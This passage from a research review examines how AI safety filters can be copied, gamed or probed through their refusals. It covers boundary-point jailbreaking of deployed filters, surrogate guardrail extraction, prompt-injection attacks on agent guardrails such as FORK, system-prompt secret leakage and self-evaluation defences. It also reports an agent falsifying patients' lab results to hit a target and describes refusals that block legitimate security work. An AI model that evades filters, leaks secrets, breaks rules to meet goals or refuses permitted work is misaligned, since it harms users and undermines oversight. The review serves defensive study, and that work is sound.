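- **θ** is the disagreement coefficient, which measures how slowly labels rule out wrong boundaries. It lies between 1 and 1/ε.

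θ depends on the filters in the family that differ from the real one on at most a small share *r* of traffic. The share of traffic on which at least one of these filters differs from the real one is divided by *r*, and θ is the largest value of this ratio when *r* is at least ε. If the filter is a threshold on a scale and traffic is spread evenly along it, the other thresholds all lie within *r* of the real one. The disagreements then fill a strip 2*r* wide, so θ is 2. If the filter blocks only a very short stretch of the scale, a filter that blocks a short stretch anywhere else still differs from it on only a small share of traffic. Together, these filters differ from the real one on almost all traffic, so θ is close to 1/ε.

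Both rates omit constant factors, so they show how the number of queries grows but do not give exact counts. Suppose *d* is 100, the tolerated error is 1% and the filter abstains on 30% of traffic. With logarithms to base 2, the rate for near-boundary abstention is about 660. For random abstention, it is about 950 if θ is 1 and about 95,000 if θ is 100, its maximum. Gaikwad's headline gap, a factor of 1/ε, comes from setting θ to that maximum.

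In favourable cases θ is small and the two rates differ only by constant factors. Gaikwad's example is a linear filter whose traffic has a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the bell curve. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) shows that here, as the tolerated error shrinks, a learner who chooses which examples to ask about needs exponentially fewer labels than one who receives random examples.

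No attacker can do much better than the faster rate. A response with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits, and locating the boundary takes about *d* × log₂(1/ε) bits for some filters. Gaikwad uses Fano's inequality to turn this into a lower limit on the number of queries.

The faster rate also assumes that the abstention band is not much wider than the error the attacker will tolerate. The band in the fraud example is far too wide if the attacker wants an accuracy of 0.001. The attacker can still succeed by searching for the band's edge, but only if the edge is sharp and the attacker knows its distance from *b*. A wide band with a blurred edge would limit how precisely an attacker could locate the boundary.

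### Does the worst-case gap hold?

Gaikwad's proofs do not establish the gap of 1/ε for an attacker who can choose queries freely. The proof of the faster rate uses binary search along *d* directions and assumes that the filter's decision changes only once along each. Under that assumption, an attacker who sees only labels can also halve the interval with each query, as in one dimension. If the filter abstains at random, the attacker can repeat each unanswered query until the filter decides. This multiplies the number of queries by 1/(1 − ᾱ), which is 1.43 in the example, rather than by 1/ε.

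The proof of the slower rate has a matching weakness. It relies on *d* informative inputs that are rare in ordinary traffic and assumes that the attacker's queries rarely hit them. But in Gaikwad's model the attacker can query any input, and so could submit all *d* of them. The lower limit holds for an attacker who draws queries at random from ordinary traffic.

Gaikwad also proves that the two rules are "Blackwell-incomparable" when the filter abstains on less than half of traffic, meaning that no relabelling can turn one rule's responses into the other's. Near-boundary abstention reveals which inputs are near the boundary, which random abstention does not, but it withholds labels that random abstention sometimes gives. Gaikwad concludes that no algorithm can close the gap in the hard cases, but the proof uses thresholds on a single scale, where binary search closes the gap even though the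 rules are incomparable.

A filter could use random abstention for a share λ of queries and near-boundary abstention for the rest. A gaming adversary would need 1/(λ(1 − ᾱ)) attempts on average, which is 1.4 if λ is 1 and 14 if λ is 0.1. According to Gaikwad, no mixture beats another against both adversaries, so a defender must trade one kind of protection for the other. But if learning the boundary is about equally hard under both rules, the defender gives up little by always abstaining near it.

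### The experiment on seven tasks

Gaikwad tested copying on seven tasks, using a logistic regression model as the filter in each. The attacker sent random queries and trained a copy on the responses. In one version the filter returned only labels, and in the other it also returned a counterfactual, the nearest input on the opposite side of the boundary. The last column shows how many times fewer queries the attacker needed with counterfactuals to train a copy that disagreed with the filter on only 2% of inputs.

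| Task | Features | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| Income, from US census data | 68 | more than 25 times |
| Type of question | 384 | 40 times |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 384 | 200 times |
| Toxicity of online comments | 384 | 200 times |
| Sports news or other news | 384 | about 5 times |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 784 | about 5 times |
| Picture of a T-shirt or a pullover | 784 | about 10 times |

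The figure of 200 comes from a comparison with random queries, although the abstract describes it as a comparison with a published attack that uses only labels. Gaikwad tested the published attack, ActiveThief, only on the income task. There the counterfactual attack had about a third of ActiveThief's error after 200 queries (1.8% against 5.3%) and a sixth after 1,000 (0.1% against 0.6%). Even the reduction of more than 25 times on this task looks too high. The random attack had an error of 2.4% after 1,000 queries, while the counterfactual attack reached 1.8% after 200, which suggests a reduction of about six times.

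The copying experiment also did not test abstention, as Gaikwad acknowledges. A counterfactual, the nearest point across the boundary, reveals far more than an abstention, which shows only that the boundary is somewhere nearby. For a linear filter, a counterfactual shows both where the boundary is and which way it faces, so one exact counterfactual is in principle enough to copy the whole filter. The results are good evidence that providers should be careful about returning boundary examples, which may also endanger the privacy of training data, but they provide little evidence about how much abstentions help someone copy a filter.

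A separate test with gaming adversaries did use abstention. On two of the tasks, the attacker always succeeded within 50 queries when the filter never abstained or abstained at random 30% of the time, and never succeeded when the filter abstained near the boundary. But the comparison was unequal. Gaikwad made the band around the boundary wide enough to cover about 90% of the test inputs, and a filter that abstained that often would be useless in practice.

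### Why text is harder

Text has no single axis to search, so an attacker can't probe a chat filter by submitting the midpoint between a recipe and a request for malware. The attacker can change words, but one change may make no difference to the filter's decision while the next reverses it. In Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, attacks took a median of thousands of queries against a linear filter whose features were mostly the presence of individual words.

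A modern filter may contain something closer to an axis. Many classifiers first convert text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then separate the embeddings with a simple boundary. The classifiers in Gaikwad's four language tasks worked this way. But the attacker had the same conversion program as the filter, and the filter's counterfactuals were embeddings that need not correspond to any real sentence. Gaikwad does not know whether the results would hold for an attacker with a different program.

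Hidden conversions are not always a strong defence. When Tramèr and colleagues let a service convert the inputs itself, Lowd and Meek's search stopped working, but repeatedly retraining a copy worked about as well as before. The models tested were linear and the conversion was simple, so this is only weak evidence about language models.

Most inputs also lie far from the boundary. A filter allows nearly every question about cooking and blocks nearly every blunt request for a weapon. If an attacker is already 99% sure of the response, the query yields only 0.08 bits of information on average. An attacker who can't see scores doesn't know which blocked request came closest to the threshold, so they must first find inputs for which the outcome is uncertain, which can take most of the queries.

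An attacker also has to keep the harmful part of a request while getting it across the boundary, since anyone can get a request through by deleting that part. Lowd and Meek's spammer had a milder version of this problem, because every changed word made the sales pitch less effective.

### Results on deployed systems

These obstacles raise the number of queries an attack needs, but each query can be very cheap. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports getting past two leading filters by learning only whether each query was blocked. Anthropic's filter took about 660,000 queries ($330) and OpenAI's about 800,000 ($210). The accounts were exempt from bans, and both companies have since added countermeasures. AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries.

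A well-organised group could make this many queries. Gaikwad cites Anthropic's estimate, also from February 2026, that three rival laboratories had made about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories were trying to copy the model's abilities, not its filter.

In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates of the safeguards in ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report a rule-matching rate above 0.92 and API costs below $85. The attacker sees only the system's final output, so a refusal could come from either the filter or the model behind it. The surrogate is a small chat model that learns to respond as the whole system does, rather than as the filter alone.

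The matching rate is also based on a multiple-choice test of values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, so it does not measure where a filter's boundary lies. Two systems could agree on most of the questions and still block different requests. On jailbreak prompts, the best surrogate of ChatGPT was much less cautious than the original, with an average toxicity score from Llama Guard of 0.201, compared with 0.025 for ChatGPT.

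A rough copy can still be useful to an attacker. In an attack from the same period, described by Tramèr and colleagues, copies that agreed with the original model about 80% of the time were good enough for designing inputs that also fooled the original. Yao and colleagues measured how closely their surrogates resembled the commercial systems, but they did not measure whether inputs that got past a surrogate would also get past the real system.

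## What do refusals and their explanations give away?

A bare refusal shows an attacker which side of a filter's boundary an input fell on, and it can also reveal a fact the system was meant to protect. An explanation may also hint at what to try next. Database researchers and cryptographers faced these problems years before chat models, but their solutions only partly suit a safety filter. Experiments with AI agents suggest that explanations written under sensible rules can still help an attacker, although training can remove most of that help while keeping the explanations useful.

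### A denial that reveals the data

Suppose a database holds three confidential numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Users may ask for statistics about groups of numbers, but a program called an auditor declines any query whose answer would reveal any one of them. A user asks for the maximum of all three and learns that it is 5. The user then asks for the maximum of *a* and *b*, and the auditor declines the query.

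The denial reveals that *c* is 5. If *a* or *b* were 5, the second answer would also be 5, and *c* could still be anything up to 5, so the auditor would answer. It declines only when *a* and *b* are both below 5, and then *c* must be the maximum.

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give a more drastic example. A database reports that three numbers add up to 15, then refuses to give their maximum. A maximum above 5 would leave many possible combinations, while a maximum of exactly 5 would mean that all three numbers are 5. The refusal therefore shows that the maximum is 5, which reveals all three numbers.

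The slides also explain a remedy from Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). An auditor is simulatable if somebody without access to the data could predict each of its decisions from the queries so far and the answers already given. The auditor therefore ignores the real data when deciding, and declines a query if any data consistent with the earlier answers would make the next answer revealing.

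In the first example, the maximum of *a* and *b* might be below 5, so a simulatable auditor declines even when *a* is 5. The user could have predicted this decision from the earlier queries and answers, so it reveals nothing more about the data. However, the auditor also withholds some harmless answers. A later paper, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, proposes another mechanism to stop refusals from leaking information, for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

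### An error message that exposes an encrypted text

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that an error message could reveal an encrypted text to someone without the key. CBC is a way of encrypting a message in blocks, which were typically eight bytes long at the time. A message rarely fills its last block exactly, so the sender adds padding in a fixed format: one byte with the value 1, two bytes with the value 2, and so on. The receiver decrypts the message and checks the padding, and in some protocols it reports an error if the padding is wrong.

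An attacker who intercepts an encrypted message can alter it and send it to the receiver. In CBC, changing one encrypted block has a predictable effect on the decrypted text of the next, so when an altered message passes the padding check, the attacker can work out the original byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so this takes about 128 attempts on average, or 1,024 for an eight-byte block. The attack is practical because the padding check confirms one byte at a time. Guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among about 18 quintillion possibilities.

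Removing the error message does not necessarily hide the result of the padding check. Vaudenay pointed out that a receiver also reveals the result if it stops processing a badly padded message. Servers using IPsec, a family of standards for protecting internet traffic, discarded such messages and logged them. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could get one bit of information even from that inactivity.

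Cutting off the attacker was more effective. Version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol that secures websites, ended the session after a padding error, so an attacker had one chance in 256 of guessing the last byte of a block and one in 65,536 of guessing the last two. WTLS, a related protocol for mobile phones, sent its padding warnings unencrypted and seldom ended the session, which gave the attacker everything the method needed. A chat service that bans accounts after repeated blocks cuts off attackers much as TLS did, but the accounts AISI used to attack Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters were exempt from bans.

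To fix this, Vaudenay proposed verifying that a message is authentic before checking its padding. An altered message then fails the authenticity check, whatever its padding. The attacker already knows the message is a forgery, so they learn nothing from the rejection, just as a user learns nothing from a simulatable auditor's denial.

### Secret data and secret rules

In both cases the rules were public and the data were secret. With a safety filter, the reverse is usually true, because the attacker wrote the request and knows what it contains but does not know exactly what the filter blocks. If the attacker could predict every decision, the rule would no longer be secret. So if a filter uses a secret rule to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, some of its decisions must give the attacker information about that rule. The provider can still choose how much information to add to the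 yes or no.

Even a standard refusal may reveal which safeguard produced it. In the tests described in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the filter replaced the model's response with a fixed text, while the model refused in its own words. In one test, 28 of the 62 refusals came from the filter and the other 34 from the model. Because the evaluators knew the filter's text, they could tell exactly which refusals were which. An outsider doesn't know the text, and the paper treats telling the two apart without it as a separate research problem. If a service labels its filter's refusals, as Anthropic does for developers, the label shows which ones came from the filter.

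### A guardrail that the attacker can read

Explanations reveal more than labels. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies them in agents, which are language models that act for a user through tools such as email or online banking. A guardrail checks each action or reply the agent proposes before allowing it. When the guardrail rejects one, it adds a message to the session record so that the agent can try something else. The attacker can also read this message.

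In the main setting, the attacker sits between an honest user and the agent. The attacker sees the whole public record and can rewrite the user's messages and the results that tools return. The attacker can't see the guardrail's private reasoning or alter the user's original request, which the guardrail receives through a protected route. In a second setting, the attacker is the user.

The attacker in the main setting has an unusual advantage because they can see how the guardrail responds. In a more familiar attack on agents, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document and may never see the guardrail's response.

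### Three messages about one rent payment

A user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment to match. The genuine notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200. The attacker adds an instruction to send the rent to a different account. The agent proposes a single change to the scheduled payment, with the correct new amount but the attacker's account as the recipient. The guardrail rejects the change.

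Man and colleagues compare three messages that the guardrail could send.

| Message | What the agent does | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent:** the request can't be completed as it stands | Gives up, so the rent stays at €1,100 | Learns only that the guardrail rejected the change |
| **Explanatory:** the new recipient appears only in the notice, and must appear in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | Forges one, and the payment goes to the wrong account |
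| **Safe:** the last rent payment was €1,100 to the old account, and the request covers the amount but not the recipient | Changes only the amount | Gains no condition to satisfy with a false claim |

The explanatory message fails because it describes a test that the attacker can pass. The safe message relies on the user's original request, which the attacker can't change, and on a payment record that was already visible.

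The table is illustrative, but the researchers also recorded real runs of this scenario. With a fixed message, the agent completed the rent increase in none of five attempts. With the trained guardrail, it succeeded in four. Both versions of the guardrail rejected an update in every attempt, so the difference lay in what happened after the rejection. In one of the four successful runs, the attacker's false details led the agent to try to change a Spotify subscription. The guardrail's message identified which transaction was the subscription and which was the rent, and the agent then changed the right amount and left the recipient unchanged.

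### When is an explanation safe?

Man and colleagues call a message safe if it helps the authorised task to recover without increasing the attacker's chance of eventually achieving the harmful goal. The natural comparison is with silence, since the attacker can see whether an action took effect even if the guardrail gives no reason. Written as probabilities, a message *m* is safe if

P(task completed | *m*) > P(task completed | silence)

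and

P(attack succeeds | *m*) ≤ P(attack succeeds | silence).

The word "eventually" matters because a message may do no immediate harm but show the attacker how to improve the next attempt. Reading a message in isolation therefore can't establish that it is safe; it has to be tested against an attacker who adapts. The definition also requires an honest user with a task to recover. When the attacker is the user, there is no authorised task for an explanation to help with.

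### Training the decisions and the messages

The guardrail, called FORK, is a language model with written instructions. Under a fixed part of these instructions, only the operator and the user's authenticated request can authorise an action. The same part requires the guardrail's messages to describe a problem that someone can check independently. The messages must not reveal how the guardrail detected the problem or suggest a remedy that an attacker could carry out just by claiming something.

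Training adds two kinds of written guidance and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Decision skills cover what to approve, and disclosure skills cover what to say after a rejection. One decision skill is to let the authorised part of an action go ahead when another part is unauthorised, as in the rent example. The guardrail decides before it writes the message, so that the disclosure skills don't affect what it blocks.

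The researchers wrote 65 pairs of training tasks. Each pair has an honest goal and a harmful goal in the same environment, often involving the same kind of action, so the guardrail can't succeed by, for example, blocking every payment. The training proceeds in rounds.

1. An attacking model makes up to five attempts at each harmful goal. It reads every message and carries what it has learned into the next attempt.
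2. A program checks the state of the environment to see which goals were really achieved, whatever the agent or attacker claims.
3. A language model compares successes with failures and draws lessons from them. The attacker's lessons may use only what a real attacker could see, while the guardrail's may use the full record.
4. The attacker and the guardrail take turns updating their written skills.

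Training only against the newest attacker could reopen weaknesses that an older one had exposed. The researchers therefore keep all earlier versions and record *M*ᵢⱼ, the share of harmful goals that attacker *i* achieves against guardrail *j*. They choose the mixture of attackers with the highest success rate against the guardrails that resist it best, and the mixture of guardrails that keeps the success rate lowest against the attackers that exploit it best. *M* measures only attacks, so a guardrail that rejected everything would get a perfect score, and the researchers test honest tasks in separate runs without an attacker.

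On the training tasks, average attack success fell from 51.0% before any guardrail update to 36.5% after the first and 32.7% after the second. Two further updates did not lower it further, and the researchers froze the second version for their tests.

### Results against an adaptive attacker

The main test, FORK-World, contains 677 scenarios adapted from published benchmarks. The user is honest in 474 of them and is the attacker in the other 203. GLM-5, a different model from the one used in training, plays the attacker. It gets five separate attempts at each scenario and is counted as successful if any of them works, which gives a higher success rate than a single attempt would.

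In the scenarios with an honest user, attack success averaged 78.4% without a guardrail, 55.0% with TS-Guard (the best of the three competing guardrails) and 14.1% with FORK. The rates are averaged across three agents (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-Next-80B), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as FORK's guardrail. With no attacker present, the agents completed 87.1% of honest tasks on average with FORK, half a percentage point less than without it.

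A strong model contributed to FORK's results, and not all of its competitors used that model. With the smaller open model Qwen3-32B as the guardrail, attack success averaged 23.9%, still less than half of TS-Guard's figure. Protection was weaker when the attacker was the user. In that case, FORK with Sonnet 4.5 cut average attack success from 62.5% to 27.5%.

FORK also did well on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark with environments and tasks it wasn't trained on. Attack success fell from 70.6% to 9.1%, and the agents completed 93.1% of the honest tasks. But this benchmark replays fixed attacks that don't respond to the guardrail's messages, so the result is evidence that FORK makes good decisions, not that its explanations are safe.

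### How much do explanations help the attacker?

To isolate the effect of explanations, Man and colleagues compared versions of the guardrail on the 474 scenarios with an honest user. In all the versions below, the agent was Qwen3-Next-80B and the guardrail ran on Qwen3-32B.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Honest tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Untrained, fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
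| Untrained, explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained decisions and explanations | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Untrained explanations raised attack success by nine percentage points, or about 43 scenarios, but the completion of honest tasks by only 1.5 points. By the researchers' own definition, these explanations were unsafe on average. The hand-written rules already prohibited the obvious mistake in the rent example, stating a condition that the attacker could fake. Either subtler hints were enough to help the attacker, or the small guardrail model did not follow its rules reliably.

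Training removed most of the damage. Attack success was within a percentage point of the rate with the silent guardrail, a difference of about four scenarios, and the agent's completion rate on honest tasks was 9.8 points higher. The reduction in attack success seems to have required an attacker who could see the messages during training. When the researchers trained the guardrail against an attacker who saw only a fixed text, attack success in the later test was 39.5%, about the same as with untrained explanations.

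Some of the danger may come from the agent rather than the attacker. On AgentDojo, a benchmark whose attacks never respond to messages, untrained explanations still raised attack success from 1.2% to 2.7%. An agent that has already accepted a planted instruction may use an explanation to repair its harmful action, just as it would repair a legitimate one. However, the rise is small, and the experiment does not test this account directly.

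### Better decisions or better messages?

A second comparison separates the two kinds of training. It used the same agent but ran the guardrail on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The recovery rate is the share of attempts in which the agent still completed the honest task, counting only attempts with at least one rejection.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Recovery rate | Honest tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
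| Untrained, fixed message | 22.8% | 38.5% | 64.0% |
| Trained decisions, fixed message | 22.6% | 58.1% | 60.1% |
| Trained decisions and messages | 22.1% | 79.2% | 86.1% |

Almost none of the reduction in successful attacks came from training the guardrail. Without a guardrail, attacks on this agent succeeded in 95.0% of scenarios. The untrained, silent guardrail lowered that rate by 72.2 percentage points, and all the training lowered it by another 0.7. Security depended on a capable guardrail that was given the user's real request and firm instructions about who could authorise an action.

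Training mainly helped honest users. Better decisions and better messages each raised the recovery rate by about 20 points. Better decisions alone slightly lowered the share of honest tasks completed under attack, because the fixed message did not show the agent what to repair. Adding the trained messages raised that share by 26 points without increasing attack success, and cut tool calls per completed task from 25.8 to 19.0.

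The headline fall from 78.4% to 14.1% is therefore poor evidence for the value of careful explanations. Better evidence is that FORK could give explanations with almost no loss of security. However, Man and colleagues trained each version only once. They also report no test of untrained explanations with Sonnet 4.5, so a stronger guardrail might follow the hand-written rules well enough without training. They acknowledge that an attacker who prepared offline against the finished guardrail might find weaknesses that they did not find in their test.

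### Refusals that reveal facts about the material

An explanation in FORK-World may reveal how the guardrail works. Other refusals leak information about the material a model is handling, as the database's denials did. Operators sometimes put passwords or private data in a model's standing instructions, and a refusal to discuss those instructions can confirm what they contain.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it or to confirm or deny guesses. An AI agent under human direction got the code out of 296 of them. Most models disclosed the code outright, but the researchers also noticed that one, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, behaved in a way that could act as a side channel, letting an attacker extract the code indirectly.

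A signal that confirms part of a secret is much more dangerous than one that confirms only the whole. A code of 16 letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values if capitals count separately, but an attacker would need at most 992 guesses if refusals confirmed one character at a time. Vaudenay's attack was practical because of this weakness. The order not to confirm or deny guesses is a plain-language version of simulatable auditing, since the model should give the same refusal to every guess. It protects the secret only if the model always obeys it.

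FORK's training produced a similar rule for confidential lists, such as a list of approved payment destinations. The guardrail may say that the destination in the request is not approved, but must not comment on any others. Otherwise a series of denials could reveal the list even if no single message did. An attacker who can propose payments to several destinations can still see which ones the guardrail allows.

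A refusal can also contain the secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which somebody tried to extract a protected value that the model had already read. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 trials, and in 27 of these the model quoted it while refusing the request. A count of refusals would have recorded those 27 leaks as successful defences. Three of the nine configurations tested never leaked the value.

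*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its answers to unrelated, harmless requests carry some information about that secret. The same was true of facts about users that a model held in memory. A provider that makes every refusal identical would still have to consider what might leak through everything else the model writes.

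If a coding assistant handles a series of routine changes and a security filter then stops one of them, an observer may suspect that the code concerned has a flaw. This is weak evidence, because filters also block harmless security work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Because the model had already disclosed the flaw, the block delayed the repair without keeping anything secret.

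### What explanations do for users

Explaining a refusal helps the user correct a misunderstanding, remove an unnecessary detail, appeal or take the work elsewhere. Without an explanation, the user has to guess the reason, and may give up on a legitimate task or keep sending requests that look increasingly suspicious.

Security researchers have a particularly strong complaint about refusals, because testing a flaw can require the same code as exploiting it. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a news report on AI refusals in cybersecurity, the same request may get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on a third. The article cites Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, as saying that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce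 it. When refusals are inconsistent and unexplained, a researcher cannot tell whether the work is forbidden, the request was badly worded or the result was chance.

Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give verified security professionals access with fewer automatic refusals. An explanation that directs a user to such a programme is useful even if it reveals nothing about the filter's threshold. But ./techtipsy objects that verification means waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and losing exemptions from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. InternetUA reports that some teams have moved to open models they can run themselves. This weakens the security case for saying little about why a request was refused, since people with harmful aims can switch too.

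Outright refusal may be a smaller problem than these complaints suggest. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compared Google's open model Gemma 4 with a version altered to refuse rarely. Both usually gave usable answers when asked to find, classify and locate flaws in code, and refusals were not the main reason for differences in usefulness. A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing. The paper also raises the concern that safety training could make answers worse without any visible sign, which could lead a security team into serious errors.

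On a chat service, an honest user who rewords a blocked request looks much like an attacker doing the same. FORK can often tell them apart because it has an authenticated request to compare with the agent's actions. An ordinary chat filter usually has only the conversation, and the person who wants the explanation also wrote the request. Man and colleagues' tests with a hostile user contain no honest tasks, so they can't show whether the benefits of explanations would outweigh the harms in chat. Until someone measures that, the strongest case is for explanations that name the relevant policy and offer a way to appeal. These help a wrongly blocked user without revealing how close the request came to passing.

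## How well does a model judge requests that it would itself answer?

In self-evaluation, a provider uses a chat model as its own safety filter. The provider asks the model, or a separate copy of it, whether a request or draft answer is harmful, and withholds the answer if the verdict is yes. The judging model usually receives a written safety policy and returns "safe" or "harmful", sometimes with a reason, as *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes.

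A model can act as a guard against harmful requests to itself because many models recognise such requests even when they answer them. But anyone who can use the model can usually ask it for the same judgement, and so may learn how the guard would classify a request before sending it. This helps an attacker only if the model they ask judges requests similarly to the guard.

### The model as its own filter

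Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) made an early case for the method in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*. They used GCG, which searches for text to add to a request, to make three small open models answer 100 harmful requests. A second model, the evaluator, then checked the request, the answer or both.

Without an evaluator, the attack succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests to a model called Vicuna. When another copy of Vicuna checked only the requests or only the answers, no attack succeeded, and when it checked both together, three did. OpenAI's moderation tool let 85 of the same requests through.

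These results are less impressive than they look. Brown and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase, which is a poor test of whether the attack really worked. The evaluator may also have reacted partly to the strange added text rather than only to the harm. Vicuna wrongly blocked only 2% of ordinary harmless requests, but 91% of them once the researchers added the meaningless text from which GCG starts its search. Few honest users write such text, so these errors would matter little in practice, but they leave open how well the evaluator would recognise a harmful request disguised in fluent text.

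The researchers then aimed the added text at the chat model and the evaluator together. The table gives the highest success rate they report for each arrangement, with Vicuna as both chat model and evaluator.

| What the evaluator checked | Attack on the chat model only | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0% | 59% |
| Answer | 0% | 67% |
| Request and answer | 3% | 49% |

In the second row, the chat model gave 67 harmful answers and the evaluator passed every one. Brown and colleagues point out that 67% is below the 95% for an undefended model, because attack text that must work on both models works less well on the chat model. They add that stronger attacks may exist. GCG normally uses a model's internal numbers, so this test best represents an attacker who has a copy of the evaluator.

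### The gap between judging and acting

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, compared models' judgements with their answers on 500 harmful requests that an attack called ReNeLLM had hidden inside innocent-looking tasks. Each model judged whether the requests were harmful and, separately, answered them. A GPT model then judged the answers.

| Model | Judged harmful | Withstood | Judged harmful but answered harmfully |
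|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 63% |

The larger Llama model was much better at judging than the smaller one but worse at withstanding the attack, so a stronger model is not necessarily more consistent. However, all 500 requests were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100% in the first column. The researchers also chose ReNeLLM partly for its high success rate. The table therefore shows how large the gap can be, but not its usual size.

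The gap may arise because the two tasks make the model attend to different parts of the input. Ding and colleagues deleted words from the input one at a time to see which most affected the output. When Qwen was judging, the 15 most influential words included 33% of the words in the original harmful request, compared with 16% when it was answering. The request to judge also moved the model's internal activations back towards those for openly harmful requests. These correlations do not establish what causes the gap.

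*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) provides stronger evidence on judging because it included harmless requests. When asked only whether a request was harmful, GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful requests, both plain and disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. It outperformed five specialised filters on the market, although the researchers could not test the main AI companies' private filters. *AfriGuard* (2026) also found that general models judged requests in African languages better than specialised filters did.

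But the general models often answered requests they had flagged. Mariaccia and colleagues put the share at up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. The language of a request can also widen the gap between recognising harm and refusing. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages but only 43.9% in languages with little training data, though the harm was still detectable in their activations.

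The gap also appears when the task is not disguised. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents ordinary work with a performance target that they could most easily meet by breaking a rule. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others to make them eligible.

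An updated version of the benchmark tested 12 models, including several from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations. When the researchers asked the other 11 to judge their own violations afterwards, the models identified between 61% (gpt-oss-20b) and 96% (Qwen3.6-Max-Preview) of them as unethical and missed the rest. They may have recognised some violations only in hindsight, because a judge sees the whole record, including the consequences.

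### Making a model act on its verdict

Ding and colleagues propose a defence called SAGE, which adds instructions to every request and needs no training. The model must first consider whether the content is harmful and whether an innocent-looking task conceals something harmful. It must then either refuse with a reason or help as usual. The model does not write out its assessment, so the defence adds little delay.

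The researchers compared SAGE with self-examination, an older method in which a model checks its own draft answer. GPT-4o scored the final answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The table shows the average scores across seven attack methods.

| Model | No defence | Self-examination | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.01 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.68 | 2.10 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.20 | 1.18 | 1.06 |

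Self-examination provided much of the protection, but it was weak against requests disguised as programming tasks, where Qwen's answers still averaged 4.10. It also blocked useful answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Gemma's score fell from 69% to 50% with self-examination but only to 66% with SAGE.

SAGE's instructions for judging and its instructions for responding both helped reduce harm. In a test on Gemma with two of the attacks, removing the judging instructions raised the average harm score from 1 to 3.58, and removing the responding instructions raised it to 2.05. A model that recognises harm does not reliably refuse unless something connects its judgement to its response.

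Ding and colleagues' headline result is that SAGE stopped 99% of attacks, which they measured by counting refusal phrases. SAGE tells the model to use one of those phrases, so this measure favours it, and the harm scores are better evidence. SAGE may also work partly by making a model more willing to refuse in general. That would fit *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which reports that such instructions affect how readily models refuse more than how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

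All seven attack methods predate SAGE. SAGE largely stopped the random-variant attack in *Depth, Not Breadth*, but the basic idea of that attack also predates SAGE. Brown and colleagues' evaluator also stopped nearly every attack until they aimed one at the evaluator itself.

*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model on its own verdicts. It has the model judge each request and its own answer, then rewards the combination.

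| | Judges its answer safe | Judges its answer harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges the request harmful** | 1 | −1 |
| **Judges the request safe** | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The model also judges whether a safe answer suits the request, and an unsuitable one turns the reward negative. This discourages the model from refusing everything.

After training, the share of harmful requests on which a model's judgement disagreed with its behaviour fell from 36% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68% to 1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers tested both models with the same four attack methods they had used in training.

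A weakness of the reward table is that it gives the model 0.5 for a harmful answer to a harmful request if the model wrongly judges both to be safe. This training can teach a model to act on what it recognises, but it may reinforce the mistakes that the model makes in both roles.

### When refusal goes but judgement remains

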